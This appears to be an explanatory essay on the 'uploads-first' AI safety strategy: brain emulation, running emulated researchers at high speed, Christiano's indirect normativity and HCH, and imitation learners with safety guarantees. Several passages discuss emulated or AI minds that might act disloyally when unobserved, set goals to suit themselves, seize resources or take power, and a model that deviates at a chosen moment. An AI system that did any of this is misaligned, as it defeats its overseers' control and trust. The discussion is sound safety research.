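# The uploads-first strategy and the loyalty of emulated safety researchers

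## What a brain emulation is and why the order of inventions matters

The uploads-first strategy is a proposal that humanity should learn to copy individual human minds into software before it builds any other artificial intelligence (AI) as capable as a person. The copied people would then do the research on making more powerful AI safe. The idea took shape between the 1990s and the 2010s among a small group of economists, philosophers and writers on AI risk, and it depends on a technology nobody has yet built.

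That technology is usually called whole brain emulation. An emulation, also called an "upload" or "em", is software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Later writers rely on the technical account in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap based on a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held in 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom called the roadmap a first draft.

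### Copying a brain without understanding it

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward behaviour, while an emulation also reproduces the internal process behind it. Suppose a system's internal state x changes under inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g turns the state into visible output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same output to within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states.

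Brains are very plausibly chaotic, meaning that tiny initial differences would grow until an emulation's behavior no longer matched the original's. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard than an exact match, requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that met this standard would act as the original person might well have acted, but it could not be used to predict what that person will do next week.

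Brain emulation assumes that a brain can be copied without understanding how it produces thought. Builders would need an inventory of the parts, a map of their connections, and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. This would work only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, a level of detail below which the particulars stop mattering. Computers have this property, so an engineer can emulate an old processor by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents in its wires. If brains lack it, as turbulent fluids do, emulation is infeasible. An informal poll at the workshop put the necessary level somewhere between a network of individually modelled neurons and a model that also follows the chemistry inside them.

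The scanning method that Sandberg and Bostrom thought simplest destroys the brain. Technicians would take the brain just after death, or from frozen storage, cut it into sections and image them all. The thinnest nerve fibres can measure 50 nanometres or less, so the workshop settled on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Any information held only in ongoing brain activity would be lost, and the emulation would probably wake with no memory of the period just before the scan. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom treat this loss as tolerable because people revived after near-drowning in icy water remain themselves even when their brain activity has stopped for a while.

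Next, software must turn the images into a model. It has to trace each fibre from section to section, find the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), classify the cells, and estimate how strong each synapse is. Sandberg and Bostrom did not know how well that strength could be estimated from shape alone. For example, biologists had mapped all 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* by 1986, but in 2008 they still lacked the detailed electrical measurements needed to emulate them.

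Finally, the model needs a powerful enough computer to run on. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed to emulate a human brain in real time at the levels of detail the workshop favoured, and when a million dollars would buy enough processing power.

| Detail in the model | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Year, by supercomputer trends | Year, by ordinary computer trends |
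|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire, with their connections | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Also the electrical state of each stretch of each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Also the concentrations of chemicals inside them | 1,000,000 | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

They concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrical detail is enough. The dates are extrapolated from 2008 hardware prices and don't account for whether scanning and interpretation will keep up. A more recent guess, in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, is that the first human emulation is likely within a few decades but not within a few years.

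The emulated brain would also need a body and surroundings, simulated or robotic, because people deprived of sensation and movement show mental deficits within days. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) lists providing these as a fourth essential technology, alongside scanning, translation and computing. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it would take little computing power compared with the brain.

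The roadmap ranks levels of success for an emulation. A low level is a program that shows generic brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep. A higher one is an "individual brain emulation", which resembles the original brain more than it resembles any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. Above that is an emulation that can fill a human job, and the limiting case is one that the person's acquaintances cannot tell from the original. The uploads-first strategy needs something near that limiting case. A program with a researcher's memories and skills could do her work, but her colleagues trusted her for her character. A scan that captured her mathematics while slightly disturbing her emotions would meet much of the technical standard but would not be good enough for the strategy.

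### What software permits that a body does not

Once a person runs as a program, the ordinary operations of computing apply to that person. The economist Robin Hanson worked through many of these operations early, and his *If Uploads Come First* (1994) is still the natural starting point.

Anyone who can read out the full state of an emulation can write it into a second machine. From here on, a copy means one running instance. Two copies of the same person are identical at the moment of copying and then diverge as their experiences differ. Hanson expected a "zoo" of more and less similar individuals, and legal puzzles, such as which of them to punish for a crime one of them committed. He thought some families of copies might be very loyal to each other and others might fight constantly.

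A saved state is a stored snapshot of an emulation, from which its keepers can start any number of identical copies. A copy restored from it after an accident loses only the experience gained since the last save. An operator who dislikes how a copy has turned out can restart from the snapshot, or can run the same person through the same situation many times with small changes. The ability to make many copies also makes theft a serious danger. Hanson imagined an emulation who loses one copy to pirates and ends up with millions of enslaved duplicates.

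Deletion requires only that someone free the hardware. Hanson wrote of copies that run out of money and face eviction from their own brains.

Speed is the property that matters most to the strategy. An emulation on faster hardware thinks faster, so at a speed-up of 1,000 it experiences 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, cites Hanson's later estimate that emulations might generally run about 1,000 times faster than biological people, and occasionally a million times faster or more. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that the processors running one brain at normal speed must lie within 300 kilometres of each other for signals to arrive on time. At a speed-up of 1,000, that distance shrinks to 300 metres. The outside world does not speed up with the emulation, so ordinary computers seem slow to a fast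 copy.

How fast the first emulations run depends on which technology matures last. If it is computing power, they will probably run slower than people do. If it is scanning or interpretation, and hardware keeps getting cheaper in the meantime, plenty of computers would already be available when the last breakthrough came. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that society might then have little time to prepare. This situation would favour the uploads-first strategy, however, because the emulated researchers could run fast from the start.

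### Emulation and the other routes

Emulation is one of several ways to make a machine as capable as a person, and they differ in where the machine's abilities come from. De novo AI is AI that people design or train from scratch. The large language models behind today's chatbots are an example, because they learn from human writing and are not copied from a brain. Neuromorphic AI uses mechanisms found in the brain but is not a copy of anyone. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a possible case in which researchers learn to simulate the small repeated circuits of the cortex, along with their learning rules, and use them as a general-purpose learning system. Eth places the emulation of a generic human brain, not any particular person's, between neuromorphic AI and emulation proper.

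An imitation reproduces a particular person's behavior without using a scan of their brain. For example, developers could train a program on one scientist's papers, letters and recorded conversations until its answers matched hers. In the roadmap's terms, this program is a simulation, because it matches her output but may produce it by a wholly different process.

These distinctions matter for safety because the routes differ in whether they carry over human values along with ability. An accurate emulation of a kind person would, on the face of it, be kind, whereas the makers of de novo AI have to put the values in themselves. Neuromorphic AI could have the brain's messiness without its compassion, which is why Eth, following Bostrom, ranks it as the most dangerous of the routes he compares.

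### Hanson's question

By 1994, after nine years in AI research, Hanson thought that designing intelligence might be one of the hardest tasks people ever face, and that understanding small pieces of the brain might be easier. He compared emulation to moving an old program onto a new computer, which a programmer who knows the language can do without knowing how the program works. So he used economics to ask what would happen if emulation arrived while human-level AI was still out of reach.

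His central example is a contract lawyer who is already an emulation and doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to finance a copy. She agrees if the copy could earn enough to find life worth living, even after repaying the loan for its hardware. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until the wage for contract law falls close to the lowest that she, or any emulation like her, will accept. Lawyers who want more lose their jobs, and a large share of those still practising are copies of her. The argument requires only a few people to be willing, provided that they don't collude to keep wages up and no government stops them.

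Selection would favour emulations who accept low pay and who value life even when it is hard or short. Because copying transmits values far more reliably than upbringing does, this evolution could reshape human values at the speed of the economy. Hanson expected the lineages that earn the best return on their investments to win in the long run, which rules out people too shy to copy themselves and people who copy themselves for pleasure. He also expected selection to favour those who regard the end of a short-lived copy as little worse than forgetting a drunken party. Lenders would speed up this selection by seeking out capable candidates with extreme and pliable values.

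Hanson thought the outcome could be good for nearly everyone. Total wealth would rise, and ordinary people who owned shares in the firms that financed emulations could stop working. He opposed delay because he thought cheaper hardware would make a late transition more abrupt and let copies of the first few dozen people fill almost every job.

None of this was a safety plan, and parts of it fit poorly with the plan that others later built on the same technology. In Hanson's world the market determines who is copied, and it does not select for trustworthiness. Eth, who favours emulation first, concedes that market pressure would probably outweigh any public preference for uploading ethical people. To keep the peace, Hanson relied on emulations living, trading and making friends among everyone else, not on their goodwill, and he warned against segregating them or treating them as property. A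 closed project that owns its researchers' saved states comes close to doing both.

### Human values by inheritance

The philosopher David Chalmers makes a simple version of the more hopeful case in *The Singularity* (2010). He expects emulations and artificially enhanced brains, which he calls "human-based AI", to have the same basic values as the people they come from. He grants that human values are flawed but sees an advantage in the flaws being familiar.

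Chalmers qualifies his claim by saying that circumstances can change the less basic values even when the basic ones stay fixed. An emulation that values its own survival, as its original did, may come to care more about emulations than about biological people. He adds that designers could widen such differences by making several emulations of one person, or by adjusting an emulation's values after starting it. The uploads-first strategy calls for many copies, and its managers would have reasons to adjust the copies' values. Chalmers's claim is also a judgement of likelihood, and the only evidence he offers is the resemblance between copy and source.

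Chalmers argues that emulation does not by itself lead beyond human intelligence, because a better emulation of a brain is only a more accurate one. Emulated people could still speed up the search for methods that do lead further. The debate is therefore about order, since even a world that gets emulation first must expect de novo AI afterwards. Emulation can change who builds that AI and how much thinking they have done beforehand.

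Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, two writers on AI risk, based a strategy on the order of inventions. Salamon (2011) outlined it for a conference on human-level AI in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* The strategy is to develop emulation before any other human-level AI, choose the first people to scan with care, and run many copies of them at high speed, so that the copies could work out how to build safe de novo AI before anyone else built an unsafe one. The people who start the copies would have no practical way to check centuries of subjective work done in a few months. They would have to rely on the copies' loyalty, meaning that the copies would keep serving the purpose for which the original was trusted even when they could get away with doing otherwise.

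## The case for running safety researchers as software first

Salamon presented the strategy on 4 August 2011 in a workshop at AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of work a person can). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014) lists the talk as joint work with Shulman. Both were on the institute's staff at the time, when it was called the Singularity Institute.

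Salamon's *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* starts from the danger of human-level AI in general. Its owners could copy it across every available computer and run it faster than a brain, and an AI as able as its designers could start improving itself. A mind with goals rearranges the world to suit them, and she thinks most large-scale rearrangements would kill us. Possible values vary much more than the values found among animals, so she compares designing a powerful AI that would leave people alone to threading a needle.

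Emulation doesn't remove this danger, because emulated researchers could design such an AI even sooner, unless all research stopped for good. Salamon names four places where things might settle: totalitarianism, human extinction, and an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid run of AI systems improving themselves) that people either do or don't control. Her question is whether passing through emulation first improves the odds of a good ending, and she thinks it probably does. Her talk and its abstract together give an argument with four premises:

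1. Emulations would have human values and a psychology that people already know something about.
2. Because emulations are a relatively known quantity, people can choose the candidates and design institutions for them before the technology arrives.
3. Emulations can run fast, so a project's lead of a few calendar years becomes a lead of centuries or millennia in subjective time.
4. Fast minds find their computers slow, which pushes them towards understanding AI in theory and away from building it by brute force.

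If all of this holds, the project that reaches emulation first has a good chance of learning to build safe de novo AI before a rival builds a dangerous one. Salamon was least sure whether anyone could make emulation arrive before de novo AI, and a workshop the same year advised against trying to speed up emulation.

### Known minds in prepared institutions

Designers of de novo AI don't know in advance what kind of mind they will get, so much of the safety work has to wait until there is something to study. But the candidates for emulation could be alive now. In her abstract, Salamon proposes using existing psychology to choose them, along with mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that lead self-interested people to serve a common purpose. For example, a project could accept a result only after a second team, rewarded for finding mistakes, has tried to refute it.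 The project could test this rule on ordinary employees years before the first scan.

She also described a more coercive possibility. One of her slides showed the Panopticon, a prison design in which unseen guards can watch any inmate at any time. A project could test one person repeatedly from the same saved state, learn how that person behaves, and give the copies narrow roles in a large structure that would be more predictable than any individual in it. Salamon called the image dystopian and acknowledged that moral objections might rule the idea out.

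She thought some advantages would remain even so. Emulations might take a longer view because they could be immortal, and might take further risks seriously because they had already lived through one radical technological change. She gave no evidence for either claim, and people who had safely lived through one upheaval might just as easily conclude that they would survive another.

Psychologists have studied people who have bodies, live at one speed and exist once each. We can only guess how much of what they have learned applies to a thousand copies of one person running at high speed. Salamon said only that emulations would "maybe" care about us, and she illustrated the downside of human values with a picture of marching soldiers. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, wrote that it would be reassuring if the first widely used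 emulations were mentally stable, loyal and humane, but as his title suggests, he did not take this for granted.

Choosing the candidates may also be harder than it looks, because the simplest scanning method destroys the brain. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a November 2023 dialogue in which Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI and others discussed a plan by the researcher known as davidad to upload people before 2040. In the comments, one person thought that anybody who volunteered would be "deeply atypical and potentially a dangerous fanatic". Others replied by pointing to astronauts, mountaineers who attempt peaks that killed earlier climbers, and people who are about to die anyway. The critic answered that space flight doesn't make death certain, and that the project could use only volunteers who were able to do the research. A dying scientist needn't be a fanatic to agree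 to a scan, but at any one time few dying scientists will also be excellent at AI safety and trustworthy with power.

### What a lead is worth

Salamon's main example is an arms race. The United States was four years ahead of the next country to build an atomic bomb. Suppose one project has the same lead in emulation, and enough hardware to run its emulated people at 1,000 times normal speed. They would have 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures before anyone else caught up.

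Four years is a long time to keep a technology to oneself. But even if rivals get emulations after six months, the leader will have had 500 subjective years alone with the technology. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

| Lead in calendar time | Subjective years at 100 times normal speed | Subjective years at 1,000 times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Four years | 400 | 4,000 |
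| Six months | 50 | 500 |
| Six weeks | about 12 | about 115 |

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, an article for *Time*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) noted that AI took more than 60 years to get from the first proposals to its 2023 abilities, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. At 1,000 times normal speed, 30 years of work takes eleven days, so six months is plenty by that measure.

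The leader also keeps working after the rival's emulations start. Call the lead L, in calendar years, and let both projects run their people at speed-up s. Let C be the subjective years of work that the rival still needs, once it has emulations, to build a dangerous AI. The rival finishes L + C/s calendar years after the leader began, and by then the leader has had

s × (L + C/s) = sL + C

subjective years. With a six-month lead, a speed-up of 1,000 and 50 years of work left for the rival, that comes to 550 years, and the rival gets through its 50 in about 18 days. If both groups had stayed biological and started half a year apart, the leader would have had 50.5 years. Emulation therefore adds nearly 500 years, and all of them come from the head start. If L is zero, emulation adds nothing.

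Salamon said that the multiplication depends on hardware. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a brain model limited to firing neurons and their connections needs 10^18 operations per second to run at normal speed, so one researcher at 1,000 times that speed needs 10^21. A commenter on the 2023 dialogue put the world's total computing power at roughly 10^22, enough to run ten such researchers if it were used for nothing else. If the model also has to follow the electrical state of each neuron, the same total runs one person at normal speed. Computing power has grown since and will probably grow further before anyone can scan a human brain, but the 4,000-year figure depends on hardware being far ahead of scanning. A project short of hardware would have to choose between one fast researcher and 1,000 copies at normal speed. Either would provide 4,000 researcher-years of work over four years,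 but each slow copy would have only four years to think about the problem.

The calculation also assumes that emulations can learn. In the comments on the dialogue, davidad wrote that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. One participant asked whether that would matter, since a copy of a mathematics olympiad medallist, scanned as she walked into the exam, might well solve the problems anyway. Another replied that she had done most of the hard learning in the months of study beforehand. An emulation of a great physicist that couldn't build on what it had newly learned would know a lot of string theory but never write another groundbreaking paper. For safety researchers with 4,000 years ahead of them, being able to learn would matter far more than being able to solve problems with what they already knew.

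The atomic bomb precedent also overstates how long the lead would last. A country that stole the bomb's design still had to produce the uranium or plutonium, but anyone who steals an emulation's file can run it on any large enough computer, so a single leak could quickly end the lead.

### Whether rivals would speed up too

In an online discussion of the 2011 workshop's report, Vladimir Nesov considered the case in which the lead is zero. He accepted that emulated researchers could spend thousands of subjective years on AI safety, while biological ones probably had 50 to 80 years before it was too late. But he saw safety research as a race against everyone building AI without solving safety, and emulation would give them the extra time too. He argued that the safety researchers' chance of winning would therefore stay about the same unless they obtained far more of the emulation technology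 than anyone else. He saw no reason to think that was likelier than solving the problem without emulation.

Wei Dai, arguing for emulation first, replied that the race to emulation would at least be fairer. Building a safe AI is much harder than building any AI, so today a safety group needs a large advantage in people and computers just to finish at the same time as its competitors. In a race to emulation, every group is trying to build the same thing, so the safety group has no extra work to do. Dai thought a small lead might be enough. The arithmetic supports this, since at a speed-up of 1,000, six weeks gives emulated researchers more than a century to work. Nesov agreed that this race offered better odds but still thought them low, because a safety group would have to gather more resources than all the AI projects put together, and much would already be lost before the race began.

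Dai also argued that the winner needn't be a safety group. Whoever dominates emulation would already have most of what advanced AI could give them, so they would have no strong reason to hurry. They could take the subjective time to think and decide that safe AI was the best way forward. Nesov answered that stupidity would be reason enough to hurry. He therefore thought people should develop the theory of safe AI beforehand, so that a winner who chose to wait would look respectable.

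The two also disagreed about where to put effort in the meantime. Nesov thought this depended on how hard AI is to build. If AI is easy, it will probably arrive before emulation, and only safety work done now can help. If AI is hard, safety is hard too, and people will have to rely on the time that emulation gives them. Dai wanted to pause work that might help unsafe AI until emulation arrived or was close.

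Dai's hope for a patient winner works only if there is one winner. Two emulation projects a few weeks apart would be in the kind of arms race Salamon described, where each side has a reason to drop safety for speed. Some later competitors might not be running people at all. A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations*, an essay in favour of a society of emulations, imagined one company that uses only uploaded humans and another that builds new minds able to hold a million items in working memory, compared with about seven for people. In the formula above, a rival that works ten times faster than the leader shrinks the last term from C to C/10 and leaves sL unchanged. So a head start still protects the leader from a cleverer rival, but only while it lasts. Other commenters suggested that governments could ban such minds, that emulations could learn to improve themselves safely, or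 that a small team of early emulations could take some decisive step to stop the competition, which would turn a research project into an attempt to take power.

### Slow computers and the pull towards theory

To an emulated researcher running at 1,000 times normal speed, an hour-long calculation would seem to take about six weeks, and a month-long one 83 years. Salamon argues in her abstract that emulated researchers could do far more thinking per unit of computing power, so they would rely on deep theoretical understanding instead of brute-force methods. This should make their AI safer, because someone who works out a design from theory is more likely to know why it behaves as it does than someone who found it by trying many variations.

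In the talk, Salamon made a related point with Yudkowsky's joke "Moore's Law of Mad Science", in which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Cheaper computing lets less able people build dangerous things. Emulations would speed up along with their computers, so from their point of view the computers would never get any faster and the law would no longer hold. Emulations could also more easily monitor the AI programs they were experimenting with. An AI that worked at the pace of ordinary people would seem almost motionless to an emulation running at 1,000 times that speed, and many copies could watch it in shifts.

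None of this would restrain a rival without emulations, whose computers would still be just as fast relative to its staff. It wouldn't fully restrain the emulated researchers either, because a project with enough hardware to run people at high speed could slow some of them down and use the freed hardware for brute-force computation.

A shortage of experiments also has a drawback. Since Salamon's talk, much of the progress in AI has come from very large training runs, and researchers have learned a great deal from results that no theory had predicted. Emulated theorists would get few such corrections, because they could write an enormous amount in the time it took one large experiment to finish.

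### Loyal researchers with the wrong answer

A commenter on *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* expected the project to fail even if it got its centuries and every copy stayed honest and loyal. The commenter guessed that a community of safety researchers with a hundred years to work, and no improvement to their minds, would pick "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone.

Yudkowsky has defended a similar view under his own name. In his *Time* article, he pointed out that people who get superhuman AI wrong on the first try don't live to learn from the mistake. A comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes him later saying that he no longer believes civilisation as it stands would solve the problem in 30 to 50 years of hard work, and that he thinks people would need to increase human intelligence first. If he is right, extra time alone won't make the strategy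 work.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that safety researchers who keep their work secret probably won't understand enough to succeed, because the problem is too hard for a small group on its own. A closed project of emulations would be about as isolated as a group can get. If the researchers ran at 1,000 times normal speed and an outside expert took a day to answer a question, they would wait nearly three years of their own time for the answer.

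The missing ability might also be philosophical. In the discussion of *A world of competing human emulations*, one participant worried that an emulated person might be unable to work out how to turn a jumble of human feelings and intuitions into definite goals, or might not care to try. Someone replied that the project could choose its first emulations for their skill at philosophy. The objector answered that this would cause political trouble because such people aren't representative and, for example, are much more likely to be atheists.

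Several people challenged the prediction of failure. One thought that a century would probably be enough if the problem has a solution at all. Another asked why the researchers would have to build anything after the hundred years. They could keep waiting if their project had no rival, but with a rival six months behind, they would have to act after roughly five centuries. The same person asked whether the critic could already see that most approaches would fail, and if so, why a whole community wouldn't see it in a hundred years. Someone else asked about a project made up of many copies of Yudkowsky.

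If a critic today can recognise a bad solution, the project can scan that critic and run as many copies as it likes. But in any field where nobody can test the answer, someone might reasonably predict that researchers will fool themselves, even without being able to predict the specific mistake.

More time also allows more checking, and at these speeds a hundred subjective years takes about 37 days. With a six-month lead, a project could spend one century finding a solution and four trying to break it, using separate teams who never see each other's work. This would probably catch errors that survive because nobody looked hard enough. It would be less likely to catch a mistake that everybody makes, and copies of one person begin with the same blind spots. The project would therefore need several different people, all trustworthy, which makes choosing candidates even harder. Checking cannot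 replace a trial on an actual superhuman system, although the researchers could run slow experiments on weaker ones.

The commenter who predicted failure saw a way to avoid it, since uploading should also make it possible to upgrade the researchers' minds. Salamon had considered this in 2011 and thought that emulations could in principle enhance themselves by altering their own brains, but she warned that they could quickly become inhuman once the editing started. A project that took this route would gain ability but lose some of the familiar psychology that had been its reason for starting with people.

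## Imitating a trusted person without scanning a brain

The uploads-first strategy cannot start until someone can scan a brain well enough to capture a person's character as well as her skills. Some writers on AI safety still wanted a trusted person to do the thinking, so they proposed imitating that person without a scan. Builders could define the imitation mathematically and have an AI reason about it, or they could train a program on the person's behaviour. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explored both approaches.

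### A goal defined by what someone would conclude

"Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's name for giving an AI a goal by describing a process that would find good values, instead of writing the values down. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, made one such process precise enough to state in mathematics. It has four steps:

1. Record a person's brain with neuroimaging, and define H as the model that a brute-force search would find to explain the recordings.
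2. Define T, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, which the person operates from a terminal.
3. Let H use T for as long as she likes to work out what should be done.
4. Take the number U that she finally enters, and build an AI whose only goal is to make U as large as possible.

Nobody ever carries out the search or runs the person. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the definition to "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)", which has one exact value that people can prove things about without being able to calculate it. Similarly, the AI would reason about what the person would decide, and it could be fairly sure that torturing people would lower U without knowing U exactly.

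The person inside the definition can steer an AI with a single number, U, because she has unlimited computing power. In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, Christiano explained that she could simulate the AI, watch how it reasons, and set U accordingly. She might use this control to make the AI replace itself with a better design.

Christiano gave the same reason for the proposal that Salamon gave for emulation. Humanity is short of time, so it makes sense to hand the philosophy to somebody who has more of it. An uploads-first project has to gain the extra centuries by getting ahead of its rivals, whereas the centuries in Christiano's proposal are hypothetical and take no calendar time. But his proposal requires an existing de novo AI that can reason about what a person would conclude and will stick to the goal it was given. Christiano did not think the proposal solved the problem of controlling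 AI, only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that wasn't obviously terrible.

Many objections were about the AI's side of the arrangement. One commenter imagined replacing the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can practically recover the original data. The definition could include a brute-force search for the data behind the code, so U would have the same value as before. People would still be confident that torture lowers U, but the AI couldn't work that out from the definition. So it isn't safe to assume the AI can follow every inference that people can. Christiano had suggested that the AI could use people's understanding of one another, for example by asking them. The commenter doubted this would work, because people don't know how to define "torture" formally either.

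Until the AI has worked out roughly what U rewards, nothing in its goal protects anyone. Another commenter worried that it would start by gathering resources and that people might not survive this. Someone replied that an AI smart enough to see that it should take over the world could also see that it should avoid destroying it, and that an AI with realistic computing power might be more likely to achieve nothing.

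Other objections concerned the person. One commenter said that if he were locked in a box for life to answer a moral question, he might go mad or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would first make herself a pleasant place to live and create colleagues, perhaps from copies of herself. Critics answered that this much freedom was dangerous, because she might put off the problem forever in favour of simulated company, or decide that she and her simulated friends matter more than the biological people outside and choose U to suit herself.

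The choice of model matters as well. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger. Hungry people think less clearly and give less generously, which is a reason to leave hunger out of H. But having been hungry is also part of why people care about those who are. Whoever builds the model has to decide whether to include hunger, and a small decision like this could change the answer after centuries of simulated reflection.

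One critic compared the scheme to fighting global warming by building a city on the moon devoted to the task, which is a little unfair because nobody has to build the city in Christiano's scheme. But the scheme does require a correct account, before launch, of how the AI should use the person's answer. A participant in the same discussion pointed out that no later reflection can repair a mistake in that account if the AI is already committed to it. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano later wrote that people might be able to leave even the theory of decision-making to an AI.

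### Training a program to act as the person would

Learning to imitate a person from their behaviour avoids the hypothetical computer. The program, which Christiano calls Arthur, watches a person called Hugh do a task and learns to do it as he would. In one version of the training, a third party called Eva guesses whether Hugh or Arthur did a piece of work, and the training rewards Arthur when Eva can't tell its work from Hugh's.

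Christiano's essay *Mimicry and meeting halfway* compares mimicry with having the program take whatever action its user would approve of most. Seeking approval suits weak programs, which can't fool the user, while mimicry suits very powerful ones, which can copy a person successfully. Real systems tend to be better than people at some things and worse at others, so neither method fits them well.

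A clumsy robot that learns to stack blocks by copying a skilled person's quick, one-handed movements will drop blocks where she would have placed them. It would do better to use both hands and go slowly, but a strict imitator won't do that because she never does. Christiano notes in *Against mimicry* that when a system cannot match a person exactly, the outcome depends on how it approximates her behaviour. The obvious repair is to have the system maximise something, such as a rater's score for how well it reproduced the intended behaviour. Christiano thought this sensible, and the only response that researchers really understood, but he still wanted to fix direct imitation to avoid the problems that come with maximising. A program that searches for the highest score can find actions that please the rater but that the person would never have considered.

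He also proposed that Hugh change his own way of working until Eva could no longer tell him from Arthur. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* adds that Hugh could inspect the model Eva had learned while planning these changes. The essay argues that something similar happens anyway, because researchers choose tasks that their systems can manage by methods those systems can copy. An imitated safety researcher would have to give up the parts of her work that Arthur can't copy, which may include her best ideas.

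### A person who can consult copies of herself

Even a perfect imitation of one person is only as good as that person. To get more out of imitation, Christiano, in *Humans consulting HCH*, imagined a machine that answers every question as Hugh would if he had access to the same machine. Hugh can pass part of his question to a copy of himself, who can pass part of that to another copy, and so on without end. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano called it the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems. It plays the same role as the person at the infinite computer in his 2012 proposal.

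Any real version has to stop somewhere. Suppose that each copy works for one hour and may ask ten questions, and that the consulting goes six levels deep. The number of copies is

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁶ = 1,111,111,

which comes to about 550 working years of thought from people who each worked for an hour. One commenter described how to train such a system in stages. The lowest level is a program that has learned to predict the person's answers, and each further level is a program that has learned to predict the output of the level below. The full definition is the limit of this sequence, which nobody could reach because every level needs its own round of training.

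HCH appeals to people who worry about what centuries alone would do to a copy, because each copy works for only an hour. But an hour at a time may not be enough. Supporters hope that a vast team of copies of an inexperienced business owner could draft a contract as well as an expert owner by splitting the job into small questions. Sceptics see no reason to expect the result to resemble one person thinking for a long time. Experts, such as a mathematician who has spent a decade on one problem, rely partly on things they have absorbed over years and can't easily put into a question. If safety research depends on that kind of understanding, a million copies working for an hour each won't produce it.

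### A learner that asks when it is unsure

None of this guarantees that a learned imitation will stay close to the person. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda proved a guarantee of this kind for an idealised learner in "Fully General Online Imitation Learning". "Online" means that the program learns while it acts, and "fully general" means that the world never resets, so the program can't undo a mistake by starting again.

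The learner begins with a list of candidate models of the person, each with a starting weight. Each model uses everything that has happened so far to assign a probability to every action she might take next. Whenever she acts, the learner uses Bayes' rule to raise the weights of the models that predicted her well and lower the others. It then keeps the models whose weight is above a threshold and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the learner hands the decision to the person.

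Suppose that two models of a safety researcher are still plausible, and she is about to launch an experiment.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Chance that the learner does it unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the safety test first | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Get a second opinion | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Skip the test | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask her to decide | – | – | 0.20 |

The learner never skips the test on its own, because one plausible model rules out skipping it. It doesn't need to ask the trusted person when all the plausible models agree.

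As long as the learner keeps the accurate model of the person, the chance that it takes any given action itself is no higher than hers. It also asks her to choose with probability q, so the total chance of the action is at most (1 + q) times what it would be if she always acted. With q at 0.20, an action that she takes one time in a thousand happens at most 1.2 times in a thousand. These factors multiply from one step to the next, so it matters that q falls toward zero over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that it does by showing that the expected sum of q cubed over all time is finite. They can then bound the chance that an event happens under the learner if it would have been unlikely with the person in charge.

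The remaining risk is that the accurate model falls below the threshold by chance. If its starting weight is w and the threshold is α, the probability that this ever happens is at most α/w. With a starting weight of one in a thousand and a threshold of one in a million, that probability is at most one in a thousand. A lower threshold is safer but keeps more models under consideration, so the learner asks more questions.

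The rule also deals with a particularly worrying kind of model, which predicts the person perfectly for a year and then stops matching her at a chosen moment. Such a model could earn a high weight, but it can't make the learner do anything the accurate model rules out.

The theorem assumes that the list includes an accurate model of the person from the start. A list broad enough to guarantee that would be far too long for any real computer to work through, and the neural networks that developers train do not keep a list or compare models in this way. The theorem also assumes that the person is available to answer questions and has seen everything the learner has seen. This is a serious restriction for a fast imitation, which would have to wait a long time for each answer. After the imitation had lived a subjective century, its history would be too long for her to read, even though her answers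 are supposed to depend on it.

### Uploading with more steps

Cole Wyeth, an AI theorist, has given the fullest recent defence of imitation as a route to safe AI. He describes alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers want, as uploading with more steps. He is confident that a more capable mind could serve a less capable one in only one case, when the more capable mind is a faster emulation of the other. He thinks his own emulation would still want to protect his family and save the world, and would feel attached to the original Wyeth. Starting from this case, he makes two kinds of claim, each in a weaker and a stronger form.

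The sufficiency claims are about whether an emulation would be good enough. The weak claim is that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original, and Wyeth is confident of this as long as nobody mistreats the emulation. The strong claim is that an emulation could act almost perfectly as an agent for what its original wanted before the upload. He thinks this is roughly true of some people but not all.

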